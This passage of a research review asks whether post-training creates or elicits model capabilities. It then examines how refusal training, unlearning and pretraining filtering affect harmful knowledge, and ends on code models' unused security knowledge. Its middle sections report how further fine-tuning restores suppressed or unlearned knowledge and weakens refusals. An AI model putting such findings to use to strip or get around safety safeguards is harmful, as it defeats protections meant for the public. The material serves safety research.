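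*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming problems. One part adapts Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In the HAS family of problems, a program must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

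Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Training it with a reward only for fully correct programs did not help, as expected from the argument about GRPO. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model could learn from this reward, but it stopped improving after about 100 steps, and almost none of its programs passed every test.

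Then they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then jumped, and the final model solved every problem in the test set. Training with partial rewards had made full solutions just common enough to be sampled and reinforced under the all-or-nothing reward.

The partial rewards never led to a full solution on PREPEND, a harder family. Practice on easier families could replace the partial rewards, but only if the problems were similar in kind. Pattern-matching problems prepared the model for HAS, while equally difficult problems about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

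In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised only separately, such as a moving box and gravity, compared with almost none before. It still failed on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. They conclude that reinforcement learning can either sharpen existing skills or produce new ones, depending on the reward, the data and the difficulty of the task. They also argue that benchmark averages obscure new skills, because the few problems that a base model never solves are averaged with easier ones.

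### Building a skill out of smaller ones

A model can fail at a long task even if it can do every step. If a task has $M$ steps and the model gets step $j$ right with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability

$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{M}p_j$$

Wang and colleagues give the example of a task with five steps, each with a 30% chance of success. The whole task then succeeds in $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of attempts. Raising each step's chance to 70% raises the task's success rate to $0.7^5$, or about 17%, which is about 70 times as high.

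They tested this with invented algebras, such as a number system with letters for digits. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight after training, with an average success rate of about 60%. The probability of getting every step right also predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously done well.

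Wang and colleagues accept that this training may add no new knowledge but still call the result a new capability. A sceptic could call the same result elicitation, because the model could already do the individual steps to some extent. They disagree about whether to define a capability by the individual steps or by the whole task, and more data cannot settle that.

The same objection is weaker against Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), because the steps themselves changed in their experiment. They pretrained a small model from scratch on a made-up system of rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter in at most 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit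 on the harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

There were 16 test problems at each of five difficulty levels. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of them, from the easiest level to the hardest. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues could see how, because they could check every line against the rules. Early successes used single rules, but valid shortcuts later became more common. The model then reused many of the same shortcuts on new problems.

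Imitating successes worked less well. When Abdulsalam and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, it improved faster at first but soon levelled off. A correct solution can contain an invalid step that didn't affect the result, and training on that solution reinforces the step too. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it makes steps that are common in failures less likely.

The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data. They emerged reliably only when that data contained enough reductions in unbroken chains. The same overall share of reductions, scattered among other steps, was not enough.

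Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. At the four levels too long for this method, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that it had never seen or needed in training.

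They reply to Yue and colleagues that the base model had the ingredients of these solutions but not, in practice, the solutions themselves. The 256-token limit complicates this claim, because with more room the pretrained model might have solved some of the harder problems one rule at a time. Part of what training added was therefore brevity. The shortcuts were still new, since the pretraining data contained none.

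Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out mathematically when a reward for the final answer can teach the right sequence of steps. They assume that the model already has a fixed set of skills and has to choose one at each step. What matters is a quantity they call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\Pr(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{skill chosen at this step})}{\Pr(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{skill not chosen at this step})}$$

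If choosing a skill leads to a correct answer in 20% of attempts and avoiding it does so in 5%, the ratio is 4, and training makes that choice more likely. In a weak model, the right choice may bring no advantage because the model usually gets the later steps wrong anyway, and training can then settle on a wrong sequence. If the right choices have a clear advantage, training finds the full sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. The proof covers new combinations of skills but assumes that no new skills are learned.

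### Correct answers that teach nothing

Rewarding correct answers does not always teach a model to solve a problem. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines maths problems that small models initially solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. On some of these, the models never improved, even though they occasionally answered correctly during training and were rewarded. The problems that showed no improvement made up 16.7% of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-3B, 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 30.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

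Chen and colleagues tried the obvious remedies. They made sure every group of eight responses contained a correct one, drew 64 responses per problem instead of eight, fine-tuned on correct solutions from elsewhere, and removed the limits on how far training could change the model. None closed the gap. They also had GPT-5 break the problems into smaller ones. The model learned the smaller problems easily but still failed the originals, which is evidence against the idea that practising the steps is generally enough.

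One likely reason is that the model reached many of its correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one example, it had to find the volume of a region, mistook the region for a flat square and still got the right number, 32. GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers to these problems lower than the reasoning behind correct answers to the hard problems that the model did learn. Updates from these problems also had little in common with updates from the rest of the training set, so progress on other problems did not carry over to these.

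This counts somewhat against both sides, because reinforcement learning could not turn these occasional successes into a dependable skill, and a correct final answer among many samples does not prove that the model already had the skill. Yue and colleagues read a few dozen solutions to guard against this second problem, but most studies of pass@k in maths rely on the final answer.

### Practical reach as the criterion

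Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that knowing which algorithm was used is not enough to tell whether post-training created a capability or elicited an existing one. Supervised fine-tuning can use the same loss function to teach a model to copy a chat style or to follow a stronger model's proofs. Reinforcement learning can amplify an existing habit or, when combined with search and feedback, find a new behaviour. They ask instead whether the behaviour was within the model's practical reach before training.

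They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce with limited sampling, search and further training. Elicitation works within this set, and capability creation enlarges it. They need the word "practical" because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so almost any output is possible in the strict sense.

Li and Liu use a standard formula to show what training can do when it has to stay close to the base model. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to some prompt, $q(y)$ the probability after training, and $R(y)$ the reward. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises

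$$\sum_y q(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ is zero:

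$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

Solving for $q(y)$ gives $p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every response. Writing that factor as $1/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$q(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The new probability is the old one times the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, rescaled. For two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

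$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose a code model has to write code that looks up a user in a database. It can write a parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection by sending the user's input separately from the command, or it can paste the input into the command, which leaves the program open to attack. The base model writes the parameterised query with probability 0.09 and pastes the input in with probability 0.90. The parameterised query gets a reward of 1, the other gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

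The odds of the secure version start at 0.09 to 0.90, or 0.1. Training multiplies them by $e^{1/0.25}=e^4$, about 55, which brings them to about 5.5. When the model writes one of the two versions, it now writes the secure one $5.5/6.5$, or about 85%, of the time. A user would see a model that rarely wrote safe queries become one that usually does, but 50 samples from the base model would almost certainly have included a safe query.

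Suppose instead that the secure version starts at one in a million and the string-built one takes up nearly all the rest. The same training still multiplies the secure version's odds by 55, but it then appears only about once in 18,000 attempts, so a user would probably never see it. $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.07 to make the two versions equally likely.

Even that assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice, the model has to write a secure query before it can earn the reward. At 16 samples per prompt, it would write about one secure query for every 62,500 times it saw the prompt. For very rare behaviour, sampling is therefore a tighter limit than the penalty. It is also more relevant to much of this dispute, because Wang and colleagues trained without the penalty, as did Yue and colleagues in their comparison of algorithms.

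### Four kinds of gain

Li and Liu distinguish four situations, according to how hard it is for the base model to produce the behaviour:

- The model already produces it regularly, and the training data contains plenty of examples. Training makes it dependable, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have similar effects. Much of the change in format and style belongs here.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up in a large enough sample. Li and Liu call making it common "tail reweighting". It can look like a new skill on a benchmark that allows one attempt, as with the parameterised query at 0.09.
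- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, meaning a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Training then needs help, such as search, tools or rewards for partial progress. The Manufactoria result fits this description.
- The behaviour is out of reach altogether, and neither the samples nor the examples contain anything to reinforce. Only new information or a different model can help. A model could not be expected to report last week's news without a source for it.

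The boundaries between these cases are not firm. Li and Liu define the last case by a base probability of exactly zero, but they say a language model almost never assigns one. In practice, this case differs from the barrier case only in how unlikely the search is to succeed. The same behaviour can also change category with the training method. With the same base model, HAS could not be learned from all-or-nothing rewards but could be learned from partial ones.

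### How the line moves with the budget

Whether a behaviour is "within practical reach" depends on the number of attempts allowed. If it has probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The table applies this formula to the probabilities from the examples above.

| Probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 1 million attempts |
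|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (parameterised query) | 9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.24% (five steps at 30% each) | 0.24% | 27% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

The five-step task is hard to classify. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond the base model if it fails 128 times in a row. With a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, the base model would usually fail all 128, but it would probably succeed at least once in 1,024. The same training, applied to the same model to make it reliable at this task, therefore counts as creating a capability if the limit is 128 attempts and as eliciting one if the limit is 1,024.

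A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on that chance, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of attempts, or about 2.3% after 128 failures. The Manufactoria result is firmer because the model failed on all 100 test problems, a total of 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.023%.

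The training run sampled more programs than the base model's test did. With the paper's default settings, each step sampled 768 programs, so the 450 steps before the jump sampled about 346,000. The number of attempts alone does not explain the success, because training with only the all-or-nothing reward sampled programs at the same rate and made no progress.

Whether a base model can reach a solution also depends on the prompt. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave base models no worked examples, which could have helped them reach more solutions. For the database lookup, asking for a parameterised query might raise the probability of getting one from one in a million to nearly 1. It would then be odd to say that later fine-tuning created the behaviour.

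Li and Liu acknowledge that reach depends on the sampling budget and method, but they don't propose a standard for either. Their criterion is still useful if researchers choose the prompts and the number of attempts before training and report results at several values of $k$. Others can check a claim that the base model wrote no secure query in 10,000 attempts with each prompt, but not a claim that it could not write secure queries. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts also limits the probability of a secure query under each prompt to about 0.03%.

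## What refusal training does to harmful knowledge

A model that refuses to give dangerous information may have lost the information or may only have learned to withhold it. Its refusals look the same either way, so researchers examine its activations, or train it further and measure how quickly the old behaviour returns.

### A wrapper over an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, considered three things fine-tuning might do to an unwanted ability. It might delete the ability, make the model rely on a different one, or leave the ability in place and add a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. To tell these possibilities apart, they needed models whose abilities they knew exactly, so they trained small ones on artificial tasks such as counting letters.

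In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count letters in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter "a" and only 0.1% for "b". They then fine-tuned the model to count only "b", using strings that often or always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". Given a string with four "a"s and five "b"s, the model could count the "b"s, or it could count the "a"s and use a wrapper that adds one. Models pretrained on few examples of counting "b" apparently took this shortcut, because they did well only on strings that followed the pattern.

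Three further tests supported this explanation:

- **Pruning.** Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of "a"s. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back and made the model worse at the new task. Deleting neurons cannot teach a model to count, so the ability must have survived.
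- **Probing.** In most cases, a probe could still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's activations.
- **Further training.** When pretraining had included plenty of both letters, the fine-tuned model relearned to count "a"s perfectly within 100 to 1,000 steps. When it had included few "b"s, this took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count only "b"s needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

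The pruning result is the most convincing because it showed that the model could still use the old ability, not just that the information was present. However, fine-tuning sometimes affected the old ability. With a higher learning rate, the probes were less accurate at recovering the old count from the models that had seen few "b"s.

Jain and colleagues also tested small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model whose pretraining data had no stories with twists. The table shows how many stories contained a twist, according to an automatic classifier. The first row is for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists most, at the higher of two learning rates.

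| Model | Before further training | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models started at 12%, so you couldn't tell from their stories that one had learned to write twists. The difference appeared in the first few hundred steps and was gone by 3,000. The percentages are rough, since one of the other models went from 88% down to 50% and back up to 75%.

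### How safety training separates requests

The plot-twist work involved no dangerous content, and its models did not learn to refuse anything. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real refusal training, using an invented language in which every input combines a task with some text. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination. For example, in English, it is harmless to ask for the design of a bicycle or the history of bombs, but not for the design of a bomb.

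The tasks in the invented language were rules for replacing one symbol with another. The model learned these rules in pretraining and learned to follow instructions in a second stage. Safety fine-tuning then taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token and to carry out safe ones as before. Jain and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model), and a form of unlearning that also makes the unwanted response less likely.

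To see whether the model processed safe and unsafe inputs differently, they averaged each layer's activations over many safe inputs to get $\mu_S$ and over many unsafe ones to get $\mu_U$. They then scored each input $x$, with activation $a(x)$, by its distance from the two averages:

$$\tau(x)=\lVert a(x)-\mu_U\rVert-\lVert a(x)-\mu_S\rVert$$

An input's score is its distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe average, so a positive score means that the input lies closer to the safe average. After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than supervised fine-tuning did.

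Jain and colleagues traced the separation to the change in the weights, $\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$. In the layers they examined, this change had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It also moved the activations mostly in directions the original weights hardly used. When they scaled $\Delta W$ beyond what training had produced, the supervised version became harder to jailbreak and maintained its performance on safe inputs. Safety fine-tuning had therefore mainly added a response to unsafe inputs, with little change to how the model processed other inputs.

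Even after safety training, the model carried out the task for some unsafe inputs, which it could do only because it retained knowledge of the rules. The activations for these inputs resembled those for safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them.

Jain and colleagues also found the clusters when they compared the pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The chat versions had learned to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so only the experiment with the invented language isolates the effect of safety fine-tuning.

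Four 2026 papers largely support this account. *Same behavior, different mechanism* confirmed that refusal in Qwen2.5 3B depends on a single direction in the model's activations. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that code models form their predictions of refusal words in the later layers. Harmful fine-tuning replaced these with compliant and code-related predictions, but a defence applied during the fine-tuning recovered 63–83% of the lost probability of opening with a refusal. *RefusalGuard* found that refusals weaken as specific internal structures degrade, and concluded that general forgetting does not adequately explain the weakening. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* accepts that refusal is a separable mechanism in the models tested so far, but not that this holds for every architecture and training method.

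The effect of refusal training on a model's other abilities can depend on the order of training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to decline both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. The models kept their general abilities and factual accuracy when the training on harmful requests came second, but both fell substantially when it came first. The lower scores may not mean that the models had lost knowledge, because a model that declines too readily also gives fewer correct answers. The paper suggests that training on harmful requests first may suppress responses in general.

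### Many small changes reduce toxicity

The wrapper in the counting experiment involved only a few neurons. Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that DPO reduces toxic language in a similar way, by turning down a small number of "toxic neurons". Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this explanation on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) and found that it accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

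Their analysis relies on the way a feed-forward layer, one of the main components of a language model, produces its output. Each neuron $i$ has a fixed vector $v_i$ and an activation $m_i$ that depends on the input, and the layer adds up their products:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i m_i v_i$$

Yang and colleagues trained a probe to tell toxic from harmless text, which gave a direction $w$ for toxicity. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is the part of $m_i v_i$ that points along $w$. DPO barely changed the vectors $v_i$, but it slightly shifted the activations $m_i$ of neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, so the reduction in toxicity was the difference between two large, opposing effects.

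To measure how much particular neurons mattered, Yang and colleagues set only those neurons in the pretrained model to their average post-DPO activations. They did this first for the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, then for all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity. They divided this second set into four groups by whether $v_i$ pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether $m_i$ had been positive or negative. The table compares the resulting drop in toxicity with the drop from DPO itself.

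| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 117% |

Together, the four groups include every neuron that moved in the right direction, or about half the network, so they are less of a discovery than they may seem. Figures can exceed 100% because the test left out the neurons that had moved the wrong way. The main finding is that the effect is spread widely, so the idea of a few decisive neurons does not carry over from the counting task to DPO.

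A widespread change can still be superficial. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in the pretrained models by about 1% each, without any fine-tuning, and reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did. The altered models' text overlapped somewhat less with reference passages, a rough sign of lower quality. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities. This is plausible for toxic language, but swearing takes little knowledge, and the experiment did not test whether a model retains dangerous facts.

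### Knowledge the model never acquired

If safety training only suppresses knowledge, a model that never had the knowledge should behave differently under further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some of the harmless documents in the final stage of pretraining.

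The test used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the two filtered ones scored 34–35%, while guessing would give 25%. When the models did not see the options side by side, the filtered ones scored near chance. Their general abilities did not suffer. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of filtered and unfiltered models by the same 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap.

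The filtered models were also slow to acquire the missing knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on related scientific text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless training on encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful content.

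However, the filtered models did well on the questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so they could still understand the facts they lacked. The models with circuit breaking knew more but did badly even with the passage.

Filtering works less well against tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that it can even increase compliance. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data, gave them all the usual safety fine-tuning, and then trained them on school maths. Afterwards, the model pretrained on unmodified data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%, perhaps because it had never seen how to handle harmful material.

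Adding material about harm worked better than leaving it out. The rate fell to 33.6% when Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful text to explain the risks, to 25.1% when they added dialogues with refusals, and to 20.0% when they added educational texts on why certain things are wrong. Their final model, SafeLM, also learned to associate unsafe text with a warning tag, which helped it avoid writing such text. Its rate was about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning.

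O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A dangerous fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. Almost any text, however, can give a model the habit of complying with requests. SafeLM's refusals therefore persist for a different reason than the filtered models' ignorance does. Its pretraining was meant to preserve information about sensitive subjects while teaching the model to treat them with care, so a refusal that survives further training does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

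### What recovery can show

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared knowledge that a model had never acquired with knowledge that researchers had tried to remove. They made two versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that had the biological knowledge in question. For the first, they used an existing unlearning method, which alters a trained model to make it forget. For the second, they used distillation from one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Zephyr wrote text, and at each token the training moved its predictions closer to those of the filtered model.

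They then trained both versions and the filtered model on school maths. The table gives each model's accuracy on biology questions, where chance is again 25%.

| Model | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr after unlearning | 28.1% | 36.3% |
| Zephyr after distillation | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| Filtered model | 24.6% | 25.2% |

The first row is strong evidence that unlearning had left the knowledge in place. School maths contains no virology, so the 8-point gain could not have come from the new training data. If maths training had made models better at taking tests in general, the other two should have improved as well.

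The second row is harder to interpret. Zephyr had learned the biology before distillation, and its score barely rose afterwards. Distillation may have erased the knowledge or suppressed it in a way that maths training does not undo. Zephyr's score also stayed about 7 points above the filtered model's, which suggests some of the knowledge was still accessible.

Rapid recovery therefore shows that the knowledge was still in the model, provided the new training could not have supplied it. If the training data contains the knowledge, researchers need a comparison with a model that never had it. The plot-twist experiment included one, and even that model improved within 30 steps. Slow recovery does not prove that the knowledge was gone, because another kind of training or a different prompt might have brought it out. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests set only a lower limit on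 what their models could be made to reveal. The evidence that knowledge is absent is better for the filtered models than for the distilled one, because the filtered models' slow recovery fits what is known about their training data.

Refusals that weaken after further training are also poor evidence about knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) found that two small models complied with many more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless instructions and answers. The increase was much smaller when one of them trained on answers it had written itself, so the new content or style of the answers was probably responsible. But a response can count as compliance without showing harmful knowledge, as when one model gave an essentially harmless response to a request for hate speech. The scores are also noisy, and in the most extreme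 case, repeating the same fine-tuning with different random seeds gave compliance rates from 73% to 82%.

No experiment here directly measured how much dangerous knowledge a model has before and after ordinary refusal training. There is still a strong case that refusal training suppresses this knowledge rather than removing it. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, yet much of it remained recoverable. Refusal training only rewards the model for declining, so it would be surprising if it removed knowledge more thoroughly.

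Durable safety may reduce a model's general performance. After the same post-training, SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU in Shang and colleagues' tests, about what guessing would give, while SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size, scored 49.6%. Maini and colleagues had found no such loss when they compared SafeLM with models pretrained on unmodified web data, so the choice of comparison model may account for part of the gap.

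### Why refusal is the easiest case

Refusal fits the view that fine-tuning changes only what a model expresses, because a model needs no new skill to decline a request. In the invented language, a refusal was a single token, and for the Llama 2 models a correction to the last layer was enough.

To write secure code, a model has to replace the flawed version with one that works. For example, it must write a parameterised database query, not just avoid one that pastes in the user's input. If the model learned the safe construction in pretraining, security fine-tuning could still be as superficial as refusal training. If the model stopped writing secure code after unrelated training, that wouldn't show whether the fine-tuning was superficial, because the model might have forgotten a recently learned skill or stopped using one it had long had.

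## Whether code models recognise the flaws they write

One way to test whether models already know how to write secure code is to compare their answers to security questions with the code they write. Patir and colleagues made the most systematic such comparison with their framework KAUGE (Knowledge-Actuation Unified Gap Evaluation), which tests whether a model understands secure coding rules, whether its programs work and withstand attacks, and whether they contain the defences the rules require.

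### Questions about the rules

KAUGE's questions come from 456 rules. Of these, 218 are from a list of secure coding practices by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and 238 are from the CERT coding standards for C and C++. A language model turned the rules into questions with fixed answers, and another model removed faulty ones, which left 6,382. The questions cover four kinds of reasoning, shown here with examples about access control:

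- Declarative questions ask what a rule states, for example whether two sentences express the same rule.
- Causal questions ask why breaking a rule is dangerous. If a website shows one user another user's profile, is the cause unchecked input or a missing permission check?
- Procedural questions ask how to apply a rule, for example in a system where each service checks permissions in its own way and some forget to.
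- Contextual questions ask whether a rule is relevant to a situation or whether the system described follows it.

Patir and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, two security-trained versions of it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Average scores were 94–97% on the OWASP rules, 87–91% on the C rules and 86–89% on the C++ rules, and the security-trained versions did no better than the original. Of the four kinds of question, every model scored lowest on causal ones in both C and C++. This could matter in practice because a programmer who knows that a value needs checking, but not why, may check the wrong thing.

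The highest scores are about as high as the test allows. A person checked 100 of the questions and found that 7 had a wrong reference answer, so a model that answered every question correctly might score only about 93%. The questions are also easier than programming because they state the rule or describe a situation that calls for it. A high score shows that a model understands a rule when it comes up, but not that the model would recall the rule while writing code.

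### From questions to code

Patir and colleagues then tested the models' code on two benchmarks that run both functional tests and attacks. CWEval has 119 tasks, each requiring a single function. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), the task descriptions involve an operation that matters for security but do not mention security. Vero, Mündler and colleagues introduced the second benchmark, BaxBench, in *BAXBENCH* (2025). Its 392 tasks each require a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server.

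Patir and colleagues measured a knowledge-actuation gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 points on BaxBench. The BaxBench gap has less to do with security than it seems, because backends that don't work also add to it. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, averaged 90.6% on the questions but wrote a working, secure backend for only 3.8% of the BaxBench tasks, a gap of about 87 points. Only 12.8% of its backends worked at all, so working but insecure programs account for just 9 points of that gap, and the rest is mostly due to difficulty building web applications.

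GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's results on CWEval are a better sign of unused knowledge. It averaged 92.3% on the questions, and 84.9% of its functions worked, but only 60.5% both worked and were secure. About a quarter therefore worked but were open to attack.

Models that did better on the questions also tended to write more secure code. Across ten models, the rank correlation was 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench, the second just short of statistical significance. But the correlation depends heavily on the three models with the lowest knowledge scores. Among the seven that scored above 90%, it is only about 0.14 on CWEval. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored slightly higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the questions (91.7% against 90.1%), but it wrote working, secure code for 40.3% of the tasks, compared with 55.5% for Haiku. Missing knowledge may well limit a model like CodeLlama-13B, which scored 74.4% on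 the questions, but it doesn't explain the differences among the stronger models.

### Four outcomes for working code

To find out why some working programs fail, Patir and colleagues listed the combinations of rules that should block each attack. Language models then judged whether each working program followed one of these combinations. Together with the result of the attack, this gives four outcomes:

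- **Principled success.** The program contains an expected defence and blocks the attack. In one task, a model looked up a username and password with a parameterised query, so the injection attack failed.
- **Secure by other means.** The program blocks the attack in a way that is not on the list. In one task, an attacker could try to reach files outside a folder by manipulating the file path. The model checked that the final path was still inside the folder, while the list expected a set of permitted paths or a specific way of standardising them.
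- **Compliant but vulnerable.** The program appears to follow the rule, but the attack succeeds. In one task, an attacker could add extra headers to a web server's response by putting line breaks into a value. The model did check the value, but only for whether it could be encoded as UTF-8, a standard text encoding that allows line breaks.
- **Actuation failure.** The attack succeeds, and the program has no sign of the defence. In one case, a model put a user's input straight into a web page, where an attacker's script would run.

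Principled success was the most common outcome. Of the two kinds of failure, only the second is a clear case of unused knowledge. In the first, the model that checked for UTF-8 knew to validate the input but apparently didn't know what made the input dangerous, which is the kind of reasoning the causal questions test. In the second, the model that left the web page unprotected could explain the relevant rule when asked, according to Patir and colleagues, so it probably failed to notice that the rule applied.

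These categories are approximate. The automatic verdicts on whether a program followed the rules matched a person's about 82% of the time, and the two judging models gave different verdicts on about a fifth of the individual rules.

### Models reviewing their own code

A more direct test is to show a model its own flawed code. Blain and Noiseux (2026) did this in *Broken by Default*, using programs whose flaws they had proved mathematically. They founded Cobalt AI and found the flaws with their own tool, COBALT, which uses the Z3 solver to search for an input that makes a calculation go wrong.

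A typical example is a C function that reserves memory for $n$ whole numbers of 4 bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at $2^{32}$. If $n=2^{30}+1$, the function needs $4n=2^{32}+4$ bytes, but the calculation gives 4. The program reserves 4 bytes for more than a billion numbers, and storing them overwrites other memory. Once Z3 finds such an $n$, the overflow is certain under these assumptions.

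Blain and Noiseux asked five models to review their own code for vulnerabilities, using 89 programs with proven flaws that the models had written. Each model reviewed only its own programs. Together they flagged 70 of the 89, or 79%. GPT-4o flagged the smallest share, 12 of 18, while Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models know how to find these flaws but do not apply that knowledge when they write code.

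Asking a model to look for vulnerabilities suggests that there are some, and Blain and Noiseux's experiment had no flawless programs for comparison. A model that called every program vulnerable would have caught all 89. In the tests reported in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 flagged 365 of 400 vulnerable programs but also 305 of 400 that the dataset listed as safe. A model with that false-alarm rate would flag about 68 of 89 flawless programs, almost as many as the 70 that Blain and Noiseux counted.

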